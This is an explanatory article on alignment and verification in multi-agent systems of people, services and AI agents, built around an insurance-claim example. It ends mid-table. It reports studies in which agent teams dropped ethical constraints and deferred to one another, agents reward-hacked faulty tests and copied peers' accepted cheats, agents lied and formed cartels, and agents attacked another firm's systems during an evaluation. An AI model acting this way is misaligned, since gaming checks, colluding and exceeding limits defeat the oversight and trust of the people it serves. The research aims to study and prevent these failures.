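# Alignment and verification of multi-agent systems that combine people, services and AI agents

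## What are these systems, and what would it mean to align and verify them?

In a multi-agent system that combines people, services and AI agents, several people, organisations and programs each do part of a task, and none of them controls the whole. Insurance claims, online purchases and hospital referrals can all work this way. Researchers study whether the joint outcome respects the goals and limits people have set for it, and what evidence could show that it does.

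The subject is older than today's language models. In *Human-Agent Collectives*, Jennings and colleagues (2014) described systems in which people and software agents form short-lived teams and pass control back and forth as they work. Their main example was a disaster zone where rescuers, volunteers and drones plan searches together. They wanted rewards that make helpful behaviour worthwhile and records that let people audit each decision later, because the participants belong to different organisations and may be self-interested. They called these collectives "fundamentally socio-technical systems". In a socio-technical system, people, organisations, rules and machines jointly produce the outcome.

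Researchers in that earlier tradition often gave their agents explicit goals and message formats with defined meanings. Most current agents exchange ordinary prose instead, and Dignum and Dignum (2025) warn in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that this can lead to misunderstandings and inconsistent commitments.

### Agents, services and principals

An AI agent is a language model in a software loop in which it plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a database, observes the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop, so it excludes programs that only pass a document through a language model in a fixed sequence. The study counts each running copy of an agent as a separate agent. Two agents form a multi-agent system if one can affect what the other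 does or knows, whether through a message or through a file that both can edit.

A service is conventional software, such as a payment system, that does what a caller requests through a fixed interface. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Delegation means giving another party a task and some authority to act. Principals delegate to agents, and agents can delegate to other agents.

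### A car insurance claim

Suppose a driver reverses into a post and hands the insurance claim to a personal AI agent. The insurer has a triage agent that sorts incoming claims and an assessment agent that decides what the policy covers. A repair shop's agent prepares quotes, a payment service moves the money, and a human claims officer takes the cases that the insurer's agents cannot settle.

| Party | Goal | Sees | May do |
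|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | A repaired car, soon and at little cost | The damage, the policy, whatever the personal agent reports | Instruct the personal agent; accept or dispute a settlement |
| Personal agent, for the driver | A good settlement with little effort for the driver | The driver's photos and email; messages from the insurer and the shop | File the claim, request quotes, book a repair |
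| Triage agent, for the insurer | Complete claims in the right queue | The claim form and the policy record | Ask for missing documents; send the claim to assessment or to the officer |
| Assessment agent, for the insurer | Payment of what the policy covers and no more | The triage record, the policy, the quote, past claims | Approve repairs up to $3,000; refer the rest to the officer |
| Quoting agent, for the repair shop | Profitable work that fills the workshop | Photos, parts prices, the shop's bookings | Issue and revise a quote |
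| Payment service | None of its own | Payee, amount, proof of approval | Transfer money on a valid instruction |
| Claims officer, for the insurer | Fair decisions and a manageable queue | A summary from the assessment agent; the full file on request | Approve, refuse or reopen any claim |

No party has all the information. The driver's email may mention that the bumper already had a crack, which only the driver and the personal agent can know. The shop does not know the $3,000 limit. The officer, who has the widest authority, mostly reads what another agent wrote.

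The insurance claim is invented, but several of its parts exist. Reid and colleagues mention Nemo, an Allianz system that assesses and resolves simple claims. As an example of good design, they describe a triage agent that hands off to an assessment agent by filling in fixed fields for the policy number, date and amount instead of writing a paragraph. They also note that agents may have written some of the documents customers send in.

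### Aligned parts and an aligned whole

Component alignment means that one agent behaves as its developer specified and its principal intends. System alignment means that the joint outcome meets the goals and stays within the limits people have set for the whole system. For an insurance claim, those limits come from insurance law, the wording of the policy and the insurer's own rules.

A system can fail even when every agent in it does what its principal wants. Suppose the personal agent presses for a full respray, the quoting agent offers one because the workshop has a free week, and the assessment agent refuses to pay for anything beyond the bumper. The driver still goes six weeks without a car. A system can also produce the right result when one of its agents fails. If a triage agent misreads the policy, the claim is still decided correctly if the officer catches the mistake. Experimenters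 measure one version of this difference between agents and systems by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team built from the same model. The difference between their safety or ethics scores is called the single-versus-team gap.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. They sort failures by how far the agents' goals agree and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

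Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. The triage agent might mark a claim "urgent" because the driver has no other car, and the assessment agent might take that to mean someone was hurt and send the file to the wrong queue. Hammond and colleagues produced this kind of failure with two versions of GPT-3.5, an older model. One version was trained on American rules for making way for an ambulance and the other on Indian rules. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

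Conflict involves agents whose goals differ but are not wholly opposed. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome where at least one party could have done better without another doing worse. A dispute that costs the driver and the insurer more than an early settlement would have is a conflict in this sense, even without hostility. Collusion is cooperation between agents that people wanted to compete. If the insurer invites bids from two repair shops and their quoting agents settle on the same high price, the agents have cooperated at the expense of the insurer and its customers.

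Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may do more damage. These three types of failure leave out incompetence and sabotage, which the study treats separately among its risk factors. They also fit agents with goals better than a payment service or a tired claims officer.

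### Verification and validation

A specification is a precise statement of what a component or system must and must not do. For the claim, it could include the rule that no payment leaves the insurer's account unless a party with authority for that amount has approved it. Verification produces evidence that a system meets its specification. The evidence may be a proof, a set of tests, or the record of a runtime monitor, which is a program that checks each action or message against rules while the system runs. Validation checks whether the specification covers what people need. A claims system could always obey the payment rule and pass verification, but still keep drivers waiting for months because nobody wrote a deadline into the specification.

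The behaviour a component can guarantee usually depends on its surroundings. An assume-guarantee contract states both the guaranteed behaviour and the conditions its surroundings must meet. For example, the assessment agent may pick the right policy period only if every date it receives puts the day before the month. In a similar case from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share an order form, but the buyer's agent reads 03-07-2026 as 7 March and the supplier's agent reads it as 3 July.

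Language models are difficult components for this kind of reasoning. Dignum and Dignum argue that nobody can guarantee what such a model will return, and that designers need guarantees about the parts to show later that the whole works. An agent asked to book travel to a conference may choose a flight home after the last session one time, and a cheaper flight that leaves before the final day's talks the next. The objection applies most strongly to attempts to prove something about the model itself. The insurer can still have the payment service enforce the approval rule regardless of what the model writes, as long as no agent can forge an approval.

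### Three governance tiers

How much the insurer can check or enforce depends on who runs the other agent. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three governance tiers according to the minimum common rules that bind two interacting agents.

- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent and can set rules for all of them. It trusts them because it knows where they came from.
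- **Federated governance:** several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under an agreed framework. Contracts settle matters such as liability and disputes, while common technical systems handle message formats and identity. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine although two national regulators and two air traffic control systems take part, because both countries work within one international framework.
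- **Open environments:** no authority stands over both agents, and each side has to assume that the other may be hostile. An organisation can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions. Or it can rely on voluntary standards and on attestation, meaning cryptographic or hardware evidence of which software ran or who authorised an action. Much of the public infrastructure for the second course is still immature.

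With each step outward, more of the controls pass out of the single organisation's reach.

In the claim, the link between the triage agent and the assessment agent falls under singular governance because the insurer has authority over both, even if an outside vendor supplies the model. The link between the assessment agent and the quoting agent is federated if the shop belongs to the insurer's repair network and has signed its terms. If the driver picks a garage that the insurer has never dealt with, those two agents interact in an open environment. The personal agent and the quoting agent also interact in an open environment, unless both work through a booking platform with its own rules.

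The link between the personal agent and the triage agent can fall in either of the outer tiers. Reid and colleagues count it as federated when the customer has accepted the insurer's terms of use and the insurer can rely on the customer to keep them, and as open otherwise. An insurer may also overlook the link, because it designed its claims form for people and assumes that a person is filling it in. Nobody can force an agent to declare itself, and capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. An insurer with a public claims form can therefore end up in the open tier because its customers started using agents, although the study also says that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there.

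The scheme covers pairs of agents, so it applies to the remaining links only by analogy. The claims officer is an employee and works under singular governance. The payment service has a contract with the insurer, so that link is federated. The driver's link to the personal agent depends on the terms of whichever company supplies the agent, and those terms do not bind the insurer. Reid and colleagues leave for future work the study of workplaces where people and agents delegate to one another, which is a sizeable omission for any process that can end with an officer handling the case.

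Two open protocols help connect the parts of these systems. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP, November 2024) gives agents a standard way to reach tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A, April 2025) lets agents from different makers find one another and communicate (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025, *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*). *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examined both specifications and found no rule for when a decision must go to a human and no tamper-proof log from which to reconstruct it. The Agentic AI Foundation, A2A's new home, points out that the protocol also does not describe what an agent does inside its own process. The insurer would therefore receive the shop's quote without learning how the quoting agent arrived at it.

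### How common such systems are

Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups to describe how firms used agents in mid-2026. Two uses were most common. Staff used agents internally for coding, research and scheduling, where a person or a test could check the output. For customers, firms limited agents to narrow jobs such as extracting data from documents or answering queries from a handbook.

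Deliberately connected agents were rare. When a customer-facing system contained several agents, one usually handed the case to the next with its full context, and often only one was active at a time. Coding tools were the exception, because their main agent starts helpers that work on parts of a task in parallel. The researchers had not yet seen a firm intentionally link agents from different business functions through explicit protocols. However, their evidence comes from a set of conversations, and the snapshot contains no counts.

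An earlier survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), does give counts, and they show a similar pattern. Between April and November 2025, it collected data on 86 systems in pilot or full use. Among those for which respondents named the main users, 92.5% served people and the rest served other software. About 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. Many respondents probably came from the researchers' professional networks, and the figures are now more than a year old.

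Newer reports suggest more activity, though they don't measure quite the same thing. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) announced production use of A2A in several industries. But the foundation hosted the protocol, and an organisation can support a standard without connecting its agents to anyone else's. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median large firm now runs three platforms for coordinating agents at once, which is evidence against the idea that firms have little interest in connecting their agents.

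Firms also seem to have grown more cautious about letting agents act alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on firms that use autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents said their firm let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or was preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large fall in one month may partly reflect a change in who answered.

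None of these sources counts links between agents of different organisations, but Reid and colleagues' study gives examples that show how far such links had developed. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a system in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things and lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made the purchase. Data on failures are even scarcer, because public incident databases include only harms that have become public, and firms have reputational reasons not to disclose the others.

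## Does a team of aligned agents stay aligned?

In the simplest multi-agent system, every agent runs on the same model and works for one principal towards one goal, so conflicts between principals cannot arise. The insurer's own agents come close to this. Suppose the insurer replaces its single assessment agent with a team in which one agent estimates repair costs, one reads the policy, one searches past claims, and a manager agent divides the work and assembles the decision. A model that treats drivers fairly when it handles a claim alone may treat them less fairly as part of this team, even though the agents can catch one another's lapses. In several experiments published in 2026, teams did worse than single agents.

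### One agent against a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team built from the same model on the same 12 tasks. Each task sets a business goal against an ethical constraint. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results come from its model Claude Opus 4.1.

Ten of the tasks take place in a consulting firm. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% within 18 months. It mentions that its most profitable customers include lower-income households and some minority communities, who often extend their loans and pay late fees. The researchers modelled each request on a case that a US federal agency had pursued. The bank's request is based on the case against Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending.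 The team consists of managers, specialists and interns who email one another in rounds, and a communications director who writes the final proposal. The single agent gets the same list of roles and simulates a discussion among them before it writes the proposal.

A language model then gives each proposal two scores from 1 to 7. The business score uses a rubric from consulting competitions. The ethics score uses eight criteria, such as dignity and non-discrimination, from Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The ethics score therefore measures how well a proposal follows Anthropic's specification, and Shen and colleagues do not offer it as a general measure of ethics.

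In the two software tasks, a project manager agent splits up the work, and coding agents write the program and approve one another's changes. One program recommends 50 news articles, aiming for as many views as possible, from a dataset in which false stories tend to attract more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. These tasks need no judge because the researchers could run each program on new data and count the false articles it recommended or the sepsis cases it missed.

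On average, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. Given the bank's request, one agent working alone refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed products that would improve customers' finances. It scored 2 out of 7 on business and 7 out of 7 on ethics. One team proposed finding profitable borrowers through zip codes with household incomes below $45,000, and scored 5.5 on business and 2.5 on ethics.

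Refusals account for about a fifth of the single agents' lead in ethics scores, because single agents refused more often and a refusal earns a perfect score. Their lead was 2.92 points on the seven-point scale, and 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal. The researchers also asked crowdworkers, who were not specialists in ethics or law, to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out, whatever the wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The model judge gave 0.42 and 0.85, so it somewhat exaggerated the difference.

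These tasks deliberately force a team to choose between profit and a constraint. They show which one the team tends to favor, but not how often an insurer's own agents will face such a choice.

### How a team drops a constraint

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the manager often dropped the constraint when dividing the task. The manager's instruction for each part describes what that part should produce and tends to leave out limits on the whole. An agent can then do its part well without seeing what the parts will do together. In the lending task, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those working on financial projections or web searches did not. A single agent given the whole request reasoned about the ethics explicitly.

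The same narrowing occurred in the news software. In 30 of 50 runs, the single agent combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters. The team relied on the language model alone in 37 of 50 runs. An insurer's manager agent could make a similar omission by asking for "the cheapest repair that restores the bumper". The agent that answers may not know that the bumper holds the parking sensors, because only the agent reading the driver's photos has seen them.

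Some agents noticed a problem and emailed their concerns to colleagues, who were busy with their own subtasks and did not respond. The colleagues then left the objectors out of later emails and kept exchanging work among themselves. The objections had no effect, though no agent had to decide to suppress them. By the time the communications director wrote the proposal, most of the material came from agents that had carried on working.

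Agents also deferred to one another. In one run of the news task, the agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent responsible for the ranking engine to approve it. The ranking agent had built a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without pointing out the difference. Shen and colleagues connect such behaviour to training: a model that has learned to help users also tends to accommodate other agents. In the consulting tasks, an agent that disliked a plan often added a caveat to it. The team's lending proposal ended up with a section on documenting a business justification in case regulators asked, which made the plan easier to defend but didn't reduce the harm to borrowers.

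Team structure mattered less. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting organisations with 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and found that structure had only small effects on either score. The transcripts show narrowed scope, ignored objections and deference, but not how much of the gap each one caused.

### Newer models do not reliably close the gap

If the gap came from weak training, a better-trained model should shrink it. Shen and colleagues therefore repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, and separated two effects of the upgrade with a regression:

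score = β₁ × team + β₂ × newer model + β₃ × (team and newer model)

Here β₁ is the gap between a team and a single agent when both use the older model, β₂ is the change the upgrade makes to a single agent, and β₃ is the extra change it makes to a team. The gap with the newer model is β₁ + β₃. If the upgrade only made every agent more cautious, β₃ would be zero and the gap would stay the same. For ethics in the consulting tasks, β₁ was −0.483 and β₃ was +0.438, which leaves a gap of −0.045 on the scale from 0 to 1.

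| Setting | Ethics, team minus single agent: Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Business, team minus single agent: Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Sepsis | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| News | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

The upgrade nearly closed the ethics gap in consulting and sepsis. It also removed most of the teams' business advantage in both tasks, so the newer teams behaved much like single agents. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved on ethics by about 0.21, so the gap between them stayed the same.

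OpenAI's models showed little or no gap, but this is weak evidence that they behave as well in a team as they do alone. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone, so its scores had little room to fall. Teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues also graded the GPT models against OpenAI's own published specification and found differences in only some scenarios. The largest was 1.4 points, in the lending task. They did not know whether OpenAI had trained the models on that document.

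In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, tested later Claude models in a team of a project manager and eight coders who shared a workspace but could not message one another. In their version of the sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents knew that the program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less, but no program could meet both targets on the test set of 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. The budget covers treatment for at most 14 patients, so a program that stays within it misses at least half the cases. A program that catches 95% must treat at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445 or more.

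The safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases caught or, in the news task, the percentage of recommended articles that are not misinformation. For each model, the table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored than the single agent.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

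Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the smallest gap on the news task and the largest on the other. A company that tried it only on the news task would have concluded that its teams were nearly as safe as single agents. Opus 4.5 had improved, but the sepsis column shows large gaps for two later Opus models on a closely related task. The two studies organised their teams differently, so this does not prove that later training undid the improvement. It does mean that one successful upgrade is weak evidence of how the next model or the next team will behave.

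### Nobody checks the whole

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for bystanders holding back because others could step in. They use it to describe an observable behaviour, in which agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. The phrase has a different meaning in formal theories of responsibility, which are about who could have prevented an outcome.

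For a team to catch a dangerous sepsis program, some agent must run the assembled program on real data, notice the missed patients and change something. A coder assigned one module can finish it without running the whole program. If it does see missed patients, it may decide that another agent should fix the problem, argue that nothing needs fixing, or say nothing. Staying within an assignment is often sensible, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work unasked can also do damage.

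A language model read the transcripts and marked whether any agent in each run had tested the whole program, discovered harm and attempted a fix. Srinivasan and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference is explained by intermediate behaviours. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on sepsis. Controlling for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of it.

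In the news task they accounted for only 16%, a share that just missed statistical significance. Teams discovered the harm in an average of 7% of their runs there, compared with 27% for sepsis. Even the sepsis share is not a causal estimate, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed who tested and who fixed. Some other feature of a run could have made its agents both more diligent and more cautious.

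Peer review did not reliably solve the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and review by the project manager. They tried each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, and most of the gap usually remained. One reason may be that reviewers, as in Shen and colleagues' transcripts, tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

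The most dependable repair had two parts. The project manager wrote a safety document before dividing the task and named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination raised teams to the level of single agents for all five models. The two parts seem to work in different ways. Teams with a lead did more testing and fixing, while the document did not change those rates but appears to have made each coder more cautious. On the news task, the repair brought most models within a few points of a single agent, although Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind. In consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the chain of command was enough to raise teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

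For the insurer, the equivalent would be one agent that reads the full claim file and can reopen any part of the assessment, and a written list of limits that every agent receives. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Their repair also increases spending in these tasks, because catching more sepsis cases necessarily costs more.

### Cheating by imitation

Besides overlooking or tolerating harm, agents can learn bad practices from one another. Suppose one of the insurer's agents discovers that an automatic check passes any claim marked "cosmetic damage only", and marks a claim for a bent frame that way. The claim is recorded as approved. Other agents consult past claims, find that this label gets claims approved, and use it too.

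*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this process with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Each agent was instructed not to tailor its code to the tests and to report a task it could not complete. An agent could therefore act honestly by failing the test or reporting it, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

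Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

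Two explanations fit this result, and both probably hold. Agents may treat the label "accepted" as permission. They often cited it in their written reasoning, and copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The record also shows agents how to pass, since the cheat is the only passing code they can see. This would explain why rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated.

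Warnings from honest agents worked better when the system had not marked an earlier cheat as accepted. After a message in the team chat named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if it was marked as accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Over three rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

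How long the habit of cheating lasts depends on what the agent still has in its context. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

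Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem with an impossible test. Reports from less controlled settings suggest that agents find the first cheat without help. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a flaw in the proof checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

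Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, discusses a more serious case from 2026, in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. One agent cited "peers doing it" in its reasoning as grounds for continuing. Anderson adds that the agents had probably begun looking for ways to cheat before they found one another, so their peers' behavior may have been mainly an excuse. OpenAI had also chosen models with weakened refusals for the evaluation.

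### Following the majority

Agents may conform even when no reward is at stake. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues simulated groups of agents choosing between two opinions, using nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw what all the others currently supported and stated its own choice. It had no memory and gave no reasons.

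The researchers describe the state of the group by m, the number supporting the first opinion minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for an even split. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion closely follows

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority and h measures its own leaning towards the first opinion. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.

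Take β = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time. If 95% of the group already supports the second, m is −0.9 and the probability drops to 6%. The group then stays near that lopsided state, although each of its members leans the other way. De Marzo and colleagues derive the condition for such a trap. It requires β above 1 and a leaning weaker than

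√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is about 0.27 when β is 2. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition for the open model Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% did for GPT-5-mini.

Agents that join a group temporarily can change its opinion even after they leave. In one simulation, 35 agents with a fixed opinion joined a group of 50 and later left, and the group kept the opinion they had brought. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect, because the model's own preference was too strong.

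In this study, an agent is aligned when it follows its default preference, and the pairs of options include cats against dogs, so the link to safety is an analogy. Conformity may also be weaker in other arrangements. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) tested three small open models, placing agents on a grid where each saw only four neighbours. The agents' shared bias towards "yes" or "no" explained most of the agreement, and the neighbours had little influence. Both results undermine the idea that agreement among copies of one model is independent confirmation. If three of the insurer's agents accept an estimate, they may have followed the first to answer, or each may have made the same mistake it would have made alone.

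### Can better component training suffice?

One response to these findings is to train better agents, and substantial evidence supports it. On the same consulting tasks, the gap was large with Opus 4.1 and small with Opus 4.5. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 encountered an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

Training can also change how agents treat one another. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent helped make them defer to other agents. Anderson also reports that Claude models lied and formed cartels in a simulated vending business, and stopped when Anthropic removed certain training. The agents in that simulation were competing, so the result is only indirect evidence about teams with a shared goal.

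Other results are evidence against relying on training alone. The sepsis gap was large again in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and the upgrade to Opus 4.5 did not narrow the news gap. A model's resistance to imitating its teammates may also depend on the setting. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and others in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

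Some researchers think that aligning individual models cannot be enough, even in principle. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment can justify deploying a model only if it persists when the model interacts with other aligned models. If a group of aligned models needs a separate kind of alignment, then aligning its members did not guarantee that the group would be aligned. The same problem arises when the group deals with people, institutions and changing incentives, so alignment has to be established again at every level.

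Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, reach a similar position from a review of existing methods. They want designers to aim for agreement across the whole system, which includes shared interpretations, coherent decisions and continued conformity with human values. They point out that two agents can produce different plans depending on which speaks first, and testing either agent alone would miss this. The reference to human values is essential to their proposal, because Vaid's cheating teams and De Marzo and colleagues' trapped groups agreed closely without conforming to those values.

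The experiments support the claim that good behaviour in individual agents does not automatically carry over to a team, but they cannot establish that it never will. Großmann concedes that none of the studies cited, including those by Shen and colleagues and De Marzo and colleagues, shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A defender of component training can always reply that an agent that approves a colleague's harmful plan was not properly aligned beforehand.

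That reply is fair for deference, imitation and the shunning of objectors, because these are dispositions of individual agents and training can in principle change them. It works less well for narrowed scope, because an agent that is never told about the parking sensors cannot take them into account, however good its values are. Training could teach it to ask what the repair is for, but another agent must then know the answer and have time to give it. The manager agent could also pass on the relevant limits every time, but the team's alignment would then depend on how the manager divides the work as well as on each member's dispositions.

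Srinivasan and colleagues' repair fits this reading. Without retraining any model, they gave one agent a view of the whole and the authority to act on it, put the limits in writing, and recovered most of the lost safety. This counts against the idea that an operator can infer a team's safety from its members' scores. It also counts against a strong version of the pessimistic view, since the same imperfect models behaved well once the team was better designed. Großmann's argument implies that the insurer must test the team again when it starts dealing with the claims officer and the driver's agent, but not that the team will fail.

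## What does alignment mean when the parties want different things?

The teams in the experiments above worked for one principal towards one goal. A whole insurance claim has no single principal. In the dispute over the respray, the driver, the insurer and the repair shop each wanted something different, so anyone who calls the whole system aligned needs to say whom it is aligned with.

Researchers give three kinds of answer. Some want each agent to represent its own principal loyally, under rules that turn competing demands into a fair and efficient result. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) takes this approach to AI agents that bargain. Others want to combine the preferences of everyone affected into one goal. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues for doing this with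 social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Others add limits that the principals cannot bargain away, because those limits protect people outside the deal.

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) argues for all three at once. In its example, agents for a humanitarian organisation, two governments and a logistics firm deliver medical aid after an earthquake. The humanitarian organisation prefers to deliver by need, each government puts its own citizens first, and the firm looks for cheap routes. The four agents could agree on a plan and carry it out well but still miss the people who need aid most.

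Carichon and colleagues accept that there may be no plan that satisfies everyone. They suggest choosing among Pareto-optimal plans, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. This rules out waste but leaves much undecided, since even a plan that sends all the aid to one country can be Pareto-optimal.

### Loyal agents can produce a bad result

Loyalty is already hard to secure when an agent has interests of its own and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent knows or does. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A garage that charges by the hour may work slowly, and a driver who knows nothing about bodywork cannot tell. Principals usually respond by paying for results, checking the work or threatening to go elsewhere.

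An AI agent earns no wage, but a similar problem can arise if its training rewarded answers that please people, or if its supplier takes a commission from certain repair shops. The driver sees only the settlement and has little idea what a better agent would have obtained.

Even a complete solution to this problem would not guarantee a good joint result, as a small example shows. Suppose the driver and the insurer dispute $1,000 of a repair bill, and each can buy an expert's report for $200. If both or neither buy a report, they split the $1,000 evenly. If only one does, that side gets $800 of it. The table shows what each keeps after paying for any report.

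| | Insurer buys no report | Insurer buys a report |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver buys no report** | Driver $500, insurer $500 | Driver $200, insurer $600 |
| **Driver buys a report** | Driver $600, insurer $200 | Driver $300, insurer $300 |

The driver ends up $100 better off with a report whatever the insurer does, and the same is true for the insurer. In this prisoner's dilemma, two perfectly loyal agents both buy reports, and each principal keeps $300 instead of the $500 each would have kept if neither agent had bought one.

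More skilful agents would make the same choice unless they could make binding promises to each other. Both sides would do better if the policy required them to share the cost of one jointly chosen expert and accept an even split, since each would then keep $400.

### Combining everyone's preferences

A single agent acting for both sides would have no reason to buy two reports. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies this arrangement, in which one AI system assists several people. A system that assists only one person shares that person's goal, so the person has every reason to show it what they want. When several people have different preferences, the system cannot fully satisfy them all, so it has to pursue some combination of their goals.

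Fickinger and colleagues mostly use the sum of everyone's payoffs. They also mention an egalitarian rule, which maximises the payoff of whoever does worst. If one settlement is worth $700 to the driver and $200 to the insurer, and another is worth $400 to each, the first has the higher sum, but the second is better under the egalitarian rule.

Sums also require a common scale, and many preferences come only as rankings. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that rankings bring a difficulty of their own. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

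- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- It always produces a consistent order, without circles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Designers usually give up the fourth condition, which still leaves many methods to choose from. Suppose 23 policyholders rank three priorities for the insurer's agents. The priorities are invented, but the pattern of votes comes from Conitzer and colleagues.

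| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
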